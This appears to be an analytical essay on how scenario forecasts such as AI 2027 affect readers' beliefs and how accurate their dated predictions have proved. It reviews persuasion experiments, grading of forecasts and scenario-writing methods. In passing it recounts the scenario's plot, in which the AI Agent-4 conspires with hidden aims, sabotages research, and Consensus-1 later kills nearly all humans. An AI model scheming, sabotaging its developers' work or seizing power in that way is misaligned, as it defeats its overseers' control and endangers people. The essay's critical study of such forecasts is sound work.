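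Hou and colleagues measured 13 opinions before and after reading, including who is responsible when AI causes harm and whether people might lose control of it. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured wording having little or no effect on 12 of the opinions. The evidence was inconclusive for the remaining opinion, whether AI would become as good as human teachers.

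The wording of *AI 2027* is therefore unlikely to account for much of its immediate effect on readers. But the packets did not include a machine with a secret plan. *AI 2027* describes Agent-4 in human terms and also makes it act like a conspirator, which is a claim about events rather than just wording. Hou and colleagues note that repeated exposure over months might have an effect that one sitting does not.

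The remaining 97 people read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they took a less positive view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors of 147,324 for the first change and about 37 for the second. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit a change with how well they fit no change. The result for opinions about loss of control, the topic closest to the plot of *AI 2027*, was inconclusive.

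This group had no comparison group of its own. The change in views on safety testing is also harder to interpret, because people answered different questions before and after reading, and everyone got the two sets in the same order. If people tend to answer the second set more doubtfully, confidence would seem to fall even if nobody had changed their mind. The question about society was the same both times, so that result is more reliable, but it concerns whether AI is good or bad, and people can change their minds about that without making any forecast.

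### Changes in probability

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some people saw five headlines about existential risk. Others saw headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this rise was not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

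These ratings combine two beliefs, because the question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone could give a higher rating after learning what AI might do, without expecting it to happen. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. They discuss only how the existential headlines affected those answers about present harms, and the results were inconsistent. Participants still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

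AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll. Before and after reading one of eleven short arguments, each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity largely powerless. Starting estimates across the polls averaged 24%. In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

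One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. It had the same introduction about a threat to humanity as the others, but then said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it the third most compelling, though it did poorly at raising their estimates. Some of the movement in the poll was therefore probably noise.

Counterarguments made a bigger difference. In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimate while only seven raised it. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, more people raised their estimate than lowered it. If readers of scenarios respond the same way, a story printed beside the strongest case against it could have the opposite effect from the story alone. The poll was small, though, and the reversal does not show which group's estimates were better.

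People in the polls gave lower probabilities when they chose from buttons showing ranges than when they typed a number or moved a slider. The argument from expert opinion, which mentioned a 5% chance of extinction, was the least effective at raising estimates. A commenter suggested that people had moved towards the 5% they had just read, which was below the average starting estimate. A forecast that includes its authors' probabilities might likewise make some readers less worried.

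### The Harvard book event

A talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* produced a larger average rise in estimates of the risk. At Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the survey answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. On average, they put the chance of human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment at 50.5% before the event and 56.9% after it, assuming AI companies carried on largely unimpeded.

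The rise was greatest among people who knew least about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it before.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

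Only two of the experts changed their estimates, so the experts' row is weak evidence that expertise leads people to lower their estimates. The result for newcomers is clearer. They may have changed their estimates most because the arguments were new to them, which would be reasonable, or because they knew fewer objections.

The audience also became more confident in its estimates. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 points among people who had known only a little. An hour of argument can justify a higher probability, but it less clearly justifies newcomers feeling much surer of a number they have just changed. Nobody yet knows whether their new estimates are too high, so their greater confidence doesn't prove poor calibration.

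The study had no control group. Audience members had just heard a case for high risk and may have felt some pressure to agree with it, even in an anonymous poll. They had also chosen to attend, and their starting median was in the 40–60% range, whereas the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 gave a median of 5% to a similar question without the assumption about companies. Soares spoke at the event and co-wrote both the book and the study. Because the audience heard a discussion and did not read a text, the results are weaker evidence about the effect of the book than about the effect of an hour with one of its authors.

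### A scenario that raised hopes of cooperation

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a small experiment in which 42 members of a Telegram channel for LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, estimated probabilities. About half, chosen at random, first imagined being the US president and learning that China's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly and would soon control the country's military. Their advisers recommended an immediate strike, and 38% of this group authorised it.

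The people who had read about the crisis gave higher probabilities than the other group to all four kinds of US–Chinese cooperation they were asked about. For example, they gave an average chance of 19% to a robust joint pause in AI development within 100 years, compared with 13%, and 48% to an agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons, compared with 39%.

A frightening scenario may make readers expect people to prevent what it describes. The study had only 42 participants, so the result could easily be chance, even though a combined test gave a p-value of 0.040. Readers also had to decide whether to start a war, and that decision could have affected them more than the story did. If the result is real, a researcher who asked readers of *AI 2027* only about takeover would miss part of the scenario's effect.

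### Earlier dates

People do not seem to worry more about AI when they read that its effects will come sooner. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that AI would cause large job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth was a control group. Together, the three texts increased concern about technological unemployment, but the earlier dates generally did not increase it more than the later ones. None of the dates changed support for policies such as a universal basic income.

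UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that only the text with the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry on its own. The researchers suggested that this forecast may have seemed more credible. The result does not show that the 2060 forecast worried people more than the 2026 one, because the other groups might have narrowly missed statistical significance. The texts were also brief and covered only jobs. A full scenario might make an early date more believable by explaining the events leading up to it.

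### Experts and *Situational Awareness*

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used a text much closer to *AI 2027*. Field emailed 1,090 people who worked on or studied AI, and 111 responded. Each respondent received one of four passages at random. Three were a vivid scenario from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and a well-known warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy. The fourth, the baseline, was a *WIRED* article about preventing misuse of AI that did not mention AGI or extinction.

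Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated." Concern rose slightly, but not significantly. Reactions to the passage from *Situational Awareness* and the *WIRED* article were similar. Field attributes this partly to settled views about whether AI is a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent.

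The experiment was too small to support a firm conclusion. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage if the groups were equal. A simple comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations, which is far larger than most of the effects in the other experiments. The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of Aschenbrenner's scenario.

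One expert, when asked what was most implausible or problematic about the passage they had read, wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another objected to simple extrapolation from a graph. Field does not say which passage each comment was about, but the comments suggest that some specialists distrust storytelling when they notice it. A dramatic style could make a forecast less persuasive to them and more persuasive to other readers.

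### The readers of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has reportedly had millions of readers, including Vice President Vance, and newspapers and magazines brought it to more people. The Week headlined its article *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?*, although the scenario has nearly everyone dying in 2030. The subheading calls the forecast "scary and vivid".

None of this shows what anyone came to believe. Vance might have read the scenario because he was already worried about AI, or he might have read it and disagreed. If he later supported a policy that Kokotajlo favours, he could have had other reasons. Readers who write to the authors saying the scenario changed their minds are not a random sample, since readers whose minds didn't change have less reason to write.

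There is some evidence that people have misread the AI Futures Project's forecasts. In January 2026 the group published a post on how its predicted dates had changed, with the subtitle "Correcting common misunderstandings". The people who misread the forecasts may have read the scenario carelessly or seen only a headline.

### An experiment on *AI 2027*

A better test would compare the story with a report that contained the same information. Researchers could take the chapters of *AI 2027* that cover January to October 2027, which are still in the future, and the parts of the supplements that support them. They would then write a report listing each event, its date, the evidence for it and the authors' doubts. The story would include the same evidence and doubts. Both versions would have the same length and the same named authors, and independent checkers would look for any claim that appeared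 in only one. One group would read the story, another the report, and a third something unrelated.

Each reader would answer four kinds of question.

| Subject | Example | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | How worried are you about AI takeover, from 0 to 10? | The other groups |
| Probability | What is the chance of AGI by the end of 2027? | The other groups |
| Stated uncertainty | Did the authors think AGI by the end of 2027 was more likely than not when they published the scenario? | The correct answer, which is no |
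| Calibration | What is the chance that an AI will reach a given test score by next June? | What happens |

The researchers should ask for probabilities in the same format each time, since AI Impacts found that the format affected the answers. Half the readers would give estimates before and after reading, and the other half only after. Comparing the two groups would show whether answering the questions beforehand had influenced the later estimates. The survey should also test for the conjunction fallacy by asking for the probability of a leaked safety memo and the probability of a leak followed by a vote on whether to keep using the AI.

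The test needs many more people than Field had. Ashkinaze and colleagues found two effects on policy support relative to an expert's text, the smaller of which was 0.16 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, researchers need about 610 people in each group, or about 920 at the start if a third drop out before the follow-up. They should also ask whether people had already read *AI 2027* and analyse those people separately.

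A follow-up after three months would show which effects last. Readers may remember Agent-4's plot long after they forget that the scenario's authors were unsure of Agent-4's goals. The Existential Risk Observatory measures public awareness by asking people to name three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years and checking whether they mention AI. Researchers could ask that question first at the follow-up, so that other questions don't remind people of the text before they answer. They would compare the groups with each other, because public opinion about AI might change for other reasons in the meantime.

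Suppose people who read the story gave takeover a 30% chance and people who read the report gave it 20%. The form of the text would have caused the difference, but the story might have led people to overestimate the risk, or the report might have bored them so much that they missed good evidence. Testing how well each group understood the evidence would help distinguish these explanations, as would the questions about near-term events. If the story's readers remembered the evidence as well as the report's readers did, but made larger errors on those questions because their estimates were too high, the story would have made them believe more than the evidence supported.

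Researchers could get an answer before 2035 by adding a story about a different future, such as "Plateau" from the Centre for Future Generations. Everyone would read the same evidence for and against rapid progress, then either *AI 2027* or "Plateau", and then estimate the probability of superintelligence by 2035. If the estimates averaged 60% among readers of *AI 2027* and 30% among readers of "Plateau", at least one story would have moved its readers further than the shared evidence could justify.

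## Have story-form forecasts been less accurate than others?

Kokotajlo has published two scenarios with enough predictions for specific dates in recent years to compare with events. The period covered by the 2021 scenario is nearly over, and the late 2026 chapter of *AI 2027* covers the present. Most of the people who have graded the scenarios also helped to write them.

### *What 2026 looks like*

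Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The table compares six of its claims with what happened.

| Claim | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months | Hit |
| Companies spend $100 million or more to train one model | OpenAI did so with GPT-4 | Hit |
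| The United States restricts exports of AI chips | It did so from October 2022 | Hit |
| Models answer better by reasoning in steps and using more computing power | Leading companies had adopted this by 2025 | Hit |
| AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as experts in 2025 | Meta's Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022 | Too slow |
| AI propaganda becomes powerful and helps split the internet into rival zones | Propaganda has had less effect than that | Mostly a miss |

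The figure for ChatGPT comes from Sarma and colleagues. On the *AI 2027* website, Kokotajlo and his co-authors say the 2021 scenario was right in its claims about training costs, exports and step-by-step reasoning, but got many things wrong. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, quotes one of them admitting that "AI propaganda hasn't been as effective as feared". Alexander, another co-author, wrote on Astral Codex Ten that a reader who missed the date could take the 2021 post for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years".

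Six claims picked after the fact can't measure the scenario's overall accuracy, because someone else could pick six others. The correct predictions are still impressive for 2021, but they mostly concern products, spending and techniques during a period of steady growth, and the scenario ends before AGI. The scenario was less accurate about how societies would react, a subject that makes up much more of *AI 2027*.

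### Grading *AI 2027*

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

That figure measures how fast events moved relative to the scenario, not what share of its predictions came true. OpenAI's valuation, which was $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, shows roughly how such a figure is calculated. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, after about two months. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, so on this measure reality moved at a third of the scenario's pace.

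The team made 15 such comparisons, grouped them by subject and averaged the groups. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Grouping gives the computing predictions less weight. For example, if all seven were at 100% and the other eight, in four groups, were all at 50%, the average of the 15 predictions would be 73%, but the average of the five groups would be 60%. The team preferred to average the groups because it was less uncertain about how fast computing power would grow than about what AI could do with it.

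The team turns a pace into a date by dividing the time between publication and a predicted event by that pace. The story's final acceleration begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, those 21 months become 32, so the acceleration begins in about December 2027 and ends in mid-2029. The team expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and allowing for this moved the whole period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

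The individual results varied widely. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, about a fifth of the predicted gain to 85%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew 1.04 times as fast as one version of the team's model predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as the team's published curve, which contained an error.

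Second Thoughts objected that the overall figure depended too much on test scores and data centres. The measure closest to the plot, how much AI speeds up AI research, had reached only 17% of the prediction. A member of the AI Futures Project (2026) replied in a comment that this was arguably too harsh. After publication, a METR study found that early-2025 tools had slowed programmers down, so the team lowered its estimate of the initial speed-up. The speed-up had grown during 2025, but only to about the level the team had originally assumed for the start of that year.

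Qualitative predictions were easier to meet. The team judged most of them to be on pace, including one that AI agents would be "impressive in theory" but unreliable in practice, a description that would fit many new products. *AI 2027* did badly on a more specific claim. It has OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but the team put the real lead at zero to two months. One reader asked how the team could grade its prediction about the leader without saying which company was leading.

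A preliminary update in July 2026 raised the overall pace to 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. Part of the change came from using a different set of predictions, which left out the test scores for mid-2025, including the poor result on SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025, many of which had done well. The rise from 65% therefore does not measure how much progress sped up between February and August.

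The forecasters' largest error was about public attention to AI. The survey they used showed no increase, though they thought AI had become much more prominent and wondered whether they had chosen the wrong survey. They may be right, but if forecasters can replace a measure after it contradicts their forecast, their accuracy isn't being judged independently.

### The authors' changing dates

Since publishing the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their forecasts both earlier and later. They have also changed the milestone they emphasise, so the rows of the table are not all comparable. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The standard for a "superhuman AI researcher" is higher, because a company would have to prefer relying on it alone to employing the world's best human researchers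 without AI.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

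The AI Futures Project's timelines lengthened around the end of 2025, when it published a new model. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model did, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, a Japanese commentary, gives the model's representative dates as May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence. The Romanian headline of HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) said that Kokotajlo had changed his mind. He had changed his dates but still expected the same kind of future.

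By April the forecasts had shifted back toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, cited new test results and a faster trend in the length of tasks AI could complete. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of that length's doubling time from five and a half months to four. He also cut the task length he thought an automated coder would need to handle from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change was a judgement rather than a measurement, and it brought the date closer by itself.

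In August, Lifland and his co-authors gave more weight to reports of how much faster programmers worked with AI. Kokotajlo, for example, thought AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The extra speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19 times their unaided speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months, until about May 2028. If the extra speed doubled every 3.5 months, as a reading of Anthropic's staff surveys suggested, this would take 15 months.

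Kokotajlo found it reassuring that methods based on programming speed, task length and company revenue all gave him similar dates. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the team admits in the update that it may have leaned towards its existing views without noticing. He also used *AI 2027* itself as evidence, moving his forecast one month earlier because the world seemed to be following the scenario at about 75% of its predicted pace.

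The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Its most important evidence was a METR report on Anthropic from five days earlier.

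METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, according to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026). METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined set of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the questions, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026, but stressed that this was very uncertain. The public version of the study omits the evidence for METR's conclusion that faster growth in computing power could not explain the change.

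Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times the old one. This roughly matches the two estimates, that the pace rose by 90% and that AI caused 80% of the increase (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). They calculated that the 1.7 figure was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. If AI caused only half the increase, the figure would be 1.45. In August, Kokotajlo had forecast a less than 4% chance that the figure would be as high as 1.7 by November.

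A measure of AI's help with research had been one of the scenario's worst results that summer, but a closely related measure was now ahead of schedule. Progress may have accelerated that fast, but METR's wide ranges suggest that part of the swing occurred because the quantity is hard to estimate. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He also thought the team should have changed its dates months earlier, since AI companies had already been describing the acceleration.

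Forecasters should change their forecasts when evidence arrives, and moving in both directions is better than always moving the same way. But revisions make the accuracy of the dates hard to score, because someone who gives 2028, 2031 and 2027 in turn is more likely to be close with at least one of them. The latest forecasts also assume that nobody slows AI down, so a late arrival of AGI will not count against them if governments or companies do.

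### Forecasts without a story

Forecasters who give only numbers have made large errors too. Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus community's median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. That change is much larger than any in the table above, and almost all of it was toward earlier dates. Metaculus's definition of AGI is easier to meet than many researchers' definitions, but that does not explain the change.

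A model with no plot can also be badly wrong because of one number. Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 model, *Biological Anchors*, combined estimates of spending, chip prices and improvements in algorithms, and had a median of about 2050. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quoted Alexander's later assessment that Cotra had been close on spending and chips but had put algorithmic progress at 30% a year when it was 200%. Over five years, that is the difference between multiplying efficiency by 3.7 and multiplying it by 243. She had taken the 30% estimate mainly from one paper about an easy image-recognition task.

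The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and experienced forecasters, said in 2026 that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. The experts also disagree widely, which a median doesn't show. In 2025, the institute asked how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave it at least an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it at most 30%.

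The experts erred in the opposite direction from most of the *AI 2027* team's errors for 2025, but predicting a date for AGI is different from predicting a score on a mathematics test. A survey of forecasts for 2025 allows a closer comparison. Its participants predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the result was 81%. *AI 2027* was also too optimistic. The participants underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half, whereas *AI 2027* underestimated OpenAI's revenue only slightly. *AI 2027* did no worse overall on these two subjects, though the forecasts cover different dates and companies.

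The survey's participants may also have held views similar to those in the scenario. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which Epoch AI wrote with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, says the questions help to track something like an "AI 2027 worldview". If people who share a view of AI make the same errors with and without a plot, the view explains those errors better than the plot does.

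Other forecasts have clearer scores but cover different subjects. The State of AI Report, an annual review, graded its own 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its 48% rate of full hits cannot be compared with the 65% for *AI 2027*, which measures speed. A forecaster can also raise a hit rate by making safer predictions. Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025) reduces this problem by attaching a probability to each prediction, which lets readers check its calibration. For example, its contributors gave an 80% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic would both meet their revenue goals.

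*Situational Awareness*, which is mostly argument, had a mixed record after two years. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* marks as wrong the prediction that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead, because Chinese models with published weights were only about three to six months behind. The scorecard leaves open whether AGI will arrive by 2027.

There are also too few scenarios to compare. Kokotajlo led both scenarios that have a detailed record, so a good result might reflect his skill rather than the story form. Successful forecasts also get more attention, which biases the sample. If 100 people write scenarios and each has a 5% chance of doing well by luck, about five will appear to have foresight, and readers will hear mostly about them. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after his 2021 post, and the biography that Kokotajlo and Lifland reprinted with *AI 2027*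 mentions that his earlier predictions "have held up well". Few people know how the other stories from the 2021 workshop turned out. A fair test would have many people forecast the same events, with half of them, chosen at random, writing a story first.

### What can be judged by December 2026

*AI 2027* makes claims about three kinds of things: measurable trends, reactions by institutions, and dramatic events. Of the six claims in the table predicted for the end of 2026 or earlier, four are about trends, two are about reactions by institutions, and none is about a dramatic event.

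| Claim | Kind | Date in the scenario or its model | Can anyone judge it by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading AI company has annualized revenue of $55 billion | Trend | 2026 | Yes |
| The leading company is worth $2.5 trillion | Trend | 2026 | Yes |
| AI completes three-week coding tasks with 80% reliability | Trend | End of 2026 | Only if tests can still measure it |
| AI makes research on AI software 1.9 times as fast | Trend | End of 2026 | Roughly, from surveys and estimates |
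| China merges its AI projects and concentrates its chips | Institutional reaction | Mid-2026 | Yes, and the authors had seen no sign of it by August |
| The leading company can keep out criminal hackers and disloyal staff | Institutional reaction | 2026 | Partly, depending on whether hostile AI agents count |
| China steals Agent-2 | Dramatic event | February 2027 | No |
| Agent-4 sabotages research, and the committee votes | Dramatic event | September–October 2027 | No |
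| Consensus-1 kills nearly all humans | Dramatic event | 2030 | No |

The forecast about China in *AI 2027* shows how a story can describe a situation correctly but be wrong about how people respond to it. In August, Lifland and his co-authors thought Chinese models were still several months behind the best American ones, about as *AI 2027* had predicted. They also thought its estimate that China had 12% of the world's AI computing power was still reasonable. But the Chinese government had apparently not reacted as it does in the chapter "China Wakes Up", even though being behind gave it a reason to act.

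A scenario's accuracy about trends is weak evidence that the events it predicts will happen. Suppose one person expects an AI takeover and another expects AI to remain an ordinary, profitable technology, and both give a 70% chance that a company will reach $55 billion in revenue. If it does, the result does not favour either view, because a result favours a view only if that view gave it a higher probability than the other did. Very fast progress in AI research would favour the view that an intelligence explosion will happen, since sceptics expect much slower progress. It would still not show that the resulting AI has hidden aims, or that its copies would cooperate against people.

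Another commenter on the 2025 grading pointed out that nobody can yet score the claims about alignment the way they can score claims about test results or revenue, since a model that behaves well may only seem aligned. Real events can also be dramatic without matching the story, as with the attack on Hugging Face, which resembles nothing in the 2026 chapters of *AI 2027*. The team wrote in February that even at the end of 2026 it would probably still be hard to say with much confidence whether the intelligence explosion would start in 2027.

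### The record of science fiction

Sarma and colleagues claim that science fiction "has demonstrated predictive value for discontinuous change", meaning sudden breaks with past trends. They cite cyberspace, ubiquitous social media and the attention economy as examples that appeared in fiction first, but they do not count the predictions that failed.

Without that count, the examples cannot show predictive value. Suppose 1,000 novels each contain ten ideas about future technology, and one idea in a thousand comes true by luck. Ten will come true, and a critic looking back could easily choose three as examples. The novels would still be useless as forecasts, because no reader could have known in advance which ten ideas to believe. Fiction may also help cause what it describes. William Gibson invented the word "cyberspace" in the early 1980s, and engineers who had read him later used it for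 what they were building.

Yu (2026), in *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, took a more systematic approach, scoring well-known stories against a list of the main features of how companies built and sold real AI. Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) scored highest, with 65 out of 100. Its characters spend years teaching digital pets, then struggle to keep them running after the company that made them collapses. Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) did well partly because its computer learns from people's ratings which jokes are funny, much as companies now train models on human judgements.

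Yu's scores show which features of real AI each story missed, but leave out predictions that never came true. Heinlein's computer, for example, becomes conscious once it has more neuron-like components than a human brain has neurons. Yu also chose the works and scored them himself, already knowing how AI had developed.

His results are least encouraging for sudden change. He found no work from before 2017 that predicted how quickly widely used chatbots would lead to agents making new mathematical discoveries. His five highest-scoring works all got zero for AI that makes research discoveries, which the plot of *AI 2027* depends on. A forecaster in 2016 who relied on the four already published would have had good ideas about selling and maintaining AI, but little warning that it might soon do research.

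## How can a scenario keep its story in line with its evidence?

Scenario writers can address the weaknesses of a single dated story in several ways. Writing a set of contrasting scenarios makes it harder to become attached to one path, and putting probabilities on the branches shows how unlikely a whole path is. Writing out what would happen under a policy exposes gaps in the policy. Independent analysts can estimate how likely a story is, so that its author doesn't have to judge their own work.

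### Sets of contrasting scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) built its five scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. It began with 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI and kept nine that seemed to vary independently. The nine include whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast, whether one developer is a year ahead of its rivals, and whether at least 20 countries have signed a binding safety agreement.

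CFG treated each of nine factors as true or false, which gives 512 combinations. The team went through pairs and triplets of factors and discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or of little use to policymakers. It grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories, drafted them year by year, and settled on five scenarios with two endings each.

Starting from a grid makes writers consider futures they might otherwise miss, but they still have to use judgment to decide which combinations to rule out. For example, CFG ruled out a US–Chinese arms race in any future where AI cannot greatly speed up AI research, because it thought governments would not otherwise make AI a security priority. This rule alone removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the grid. But governments might still race if they wrongly expected AI to gain that ability soon.

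CFG also left out futures in which anyone can download very powerful models and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. That is reasonable in a planning exercise, but a reader who took the five scenarios as representative would overestimate the chance of misuse.

Comments from CFG's group of 20 experts, none with direct ties to the AI industry, changed the content. An early draft assumed an arms race would lead to acute conflict. Reviewers suggested that a long standoff was also possible, so the scenario now has an ending for each. However, Kokotajlo and Lifland were in the group, and CFG used *AI 2027*'s projections of computing power as an upper limit for most of its own. In CFG's fastest scenario, the computing power used for the largest training run starts out growing 3.5-fold a year, compared with 3.4-fold in *AI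 2027*. Agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

The yearly figures in CFG's graphs come largely from the stories. The figures make the scenarios easier to compare, but they are not evidence that any scenario will happen.

CFG decided not to assign likelihoods to its scenarios so that policymakers would think about all of them. But one of its main conclusions, "Non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely", is a forecast about futures outside the set. The UK government says its five scenarios are not mutually exclusive and expects the real future to contain elements of each, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%.

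CFG lists its assumptions before each story, and this is the part of its method that other writers could copy most easily. The list for "Plateau", for example, includes the assumption that synthetic data proves costly and ineffective, so readers who expect synthetic data to work know straight away why they disagree with the scenario.

### Probabilities on the branches

An author can also show the alternatives to a single story by giving a probability at each fork. The two endings of *AI 2027* depend on whether the committee slows down and whether the safety work succeeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the committee has a 40% chance of slowing down, and that the safety work has a 50% chance of success if it does and a 20% chance if it does not. These numbers give a probability for each of the four possible outcomes.

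| Committee's decision | Safety work succeeds | Safety work fails |
|---|---|---|
| Slows down | 20% | 20% |
| Continues | 12% | 48% |

In the published endings, the committee either slows down and succeeds or continues and fails. Together these endings have a 68% chance, so the scenario leaves out outcomes that make up nearly a third of the probability. The table also shows that a vote to slow down raises the chance of success from 20% to 50%.

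The probabilities of the four outcomes have to add up to 100%, which guards against the tendency to assign too much total probability when splitting the future into more cases. The numbers would still be guesses, but critics could say which ones they disputed.

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* says it is awkward to write that something happens "with 38% probability" in the middle of a story. Scenario writers could put the figure in the margin instead.

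### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project uses the term "scenario scrutiny" for testing a policy by writing a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether everyone involved is acting in their own interest. If nobody can write such a story, the policy probably has a serious flaw. A plausible story is not enough to justify the policy, however.

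While writing the story, the team found a flaw in its plan for the United States and China to pause AI development before either had a superhuman programmer. A robust agreement would need ways to check compliance, and much of the technology for this did not exist. The team added a crash programme to develop it at an earlier point in the story, and also changed its real policy priorities.

Scenario scrutiny also helps expose vague goals. Someone who wants America to win the race to AGI has to say what the country would do with a one-year lead before China caught up, and someone who proposes retraining displaced workers has to say which jobs would be left if AI could do the new ones too.

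The result of testing a policy against a scenario depends on the scenario's story. The AI Futures Project uses the crisis over Agent-4 to test laws that make AI developers liable for harm. It finds that such laws would have little effect on a company that must either risk losing control of its AI or let China take the lead.

The same laws could matter a great deal in "Decentralised mayhem", one of the endings of CFG's "Plateau". An American company releases a capable AI model for anyone to download. In December 2027, outsiders remove its safeguards, and a wave of ransomware attacks hits retailers and local governments. The victims could sue the company, and fear of such lawsuits might have stopped it from releasing the model.

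A policy should therefore be tested in several very different futures. The AI Futures Project agrees, and says that becoming attached to one scenario is perhaps the biggest risk of its method. It also warns that authors may become more confident after writing a story while staying confused about the parts they skipped.

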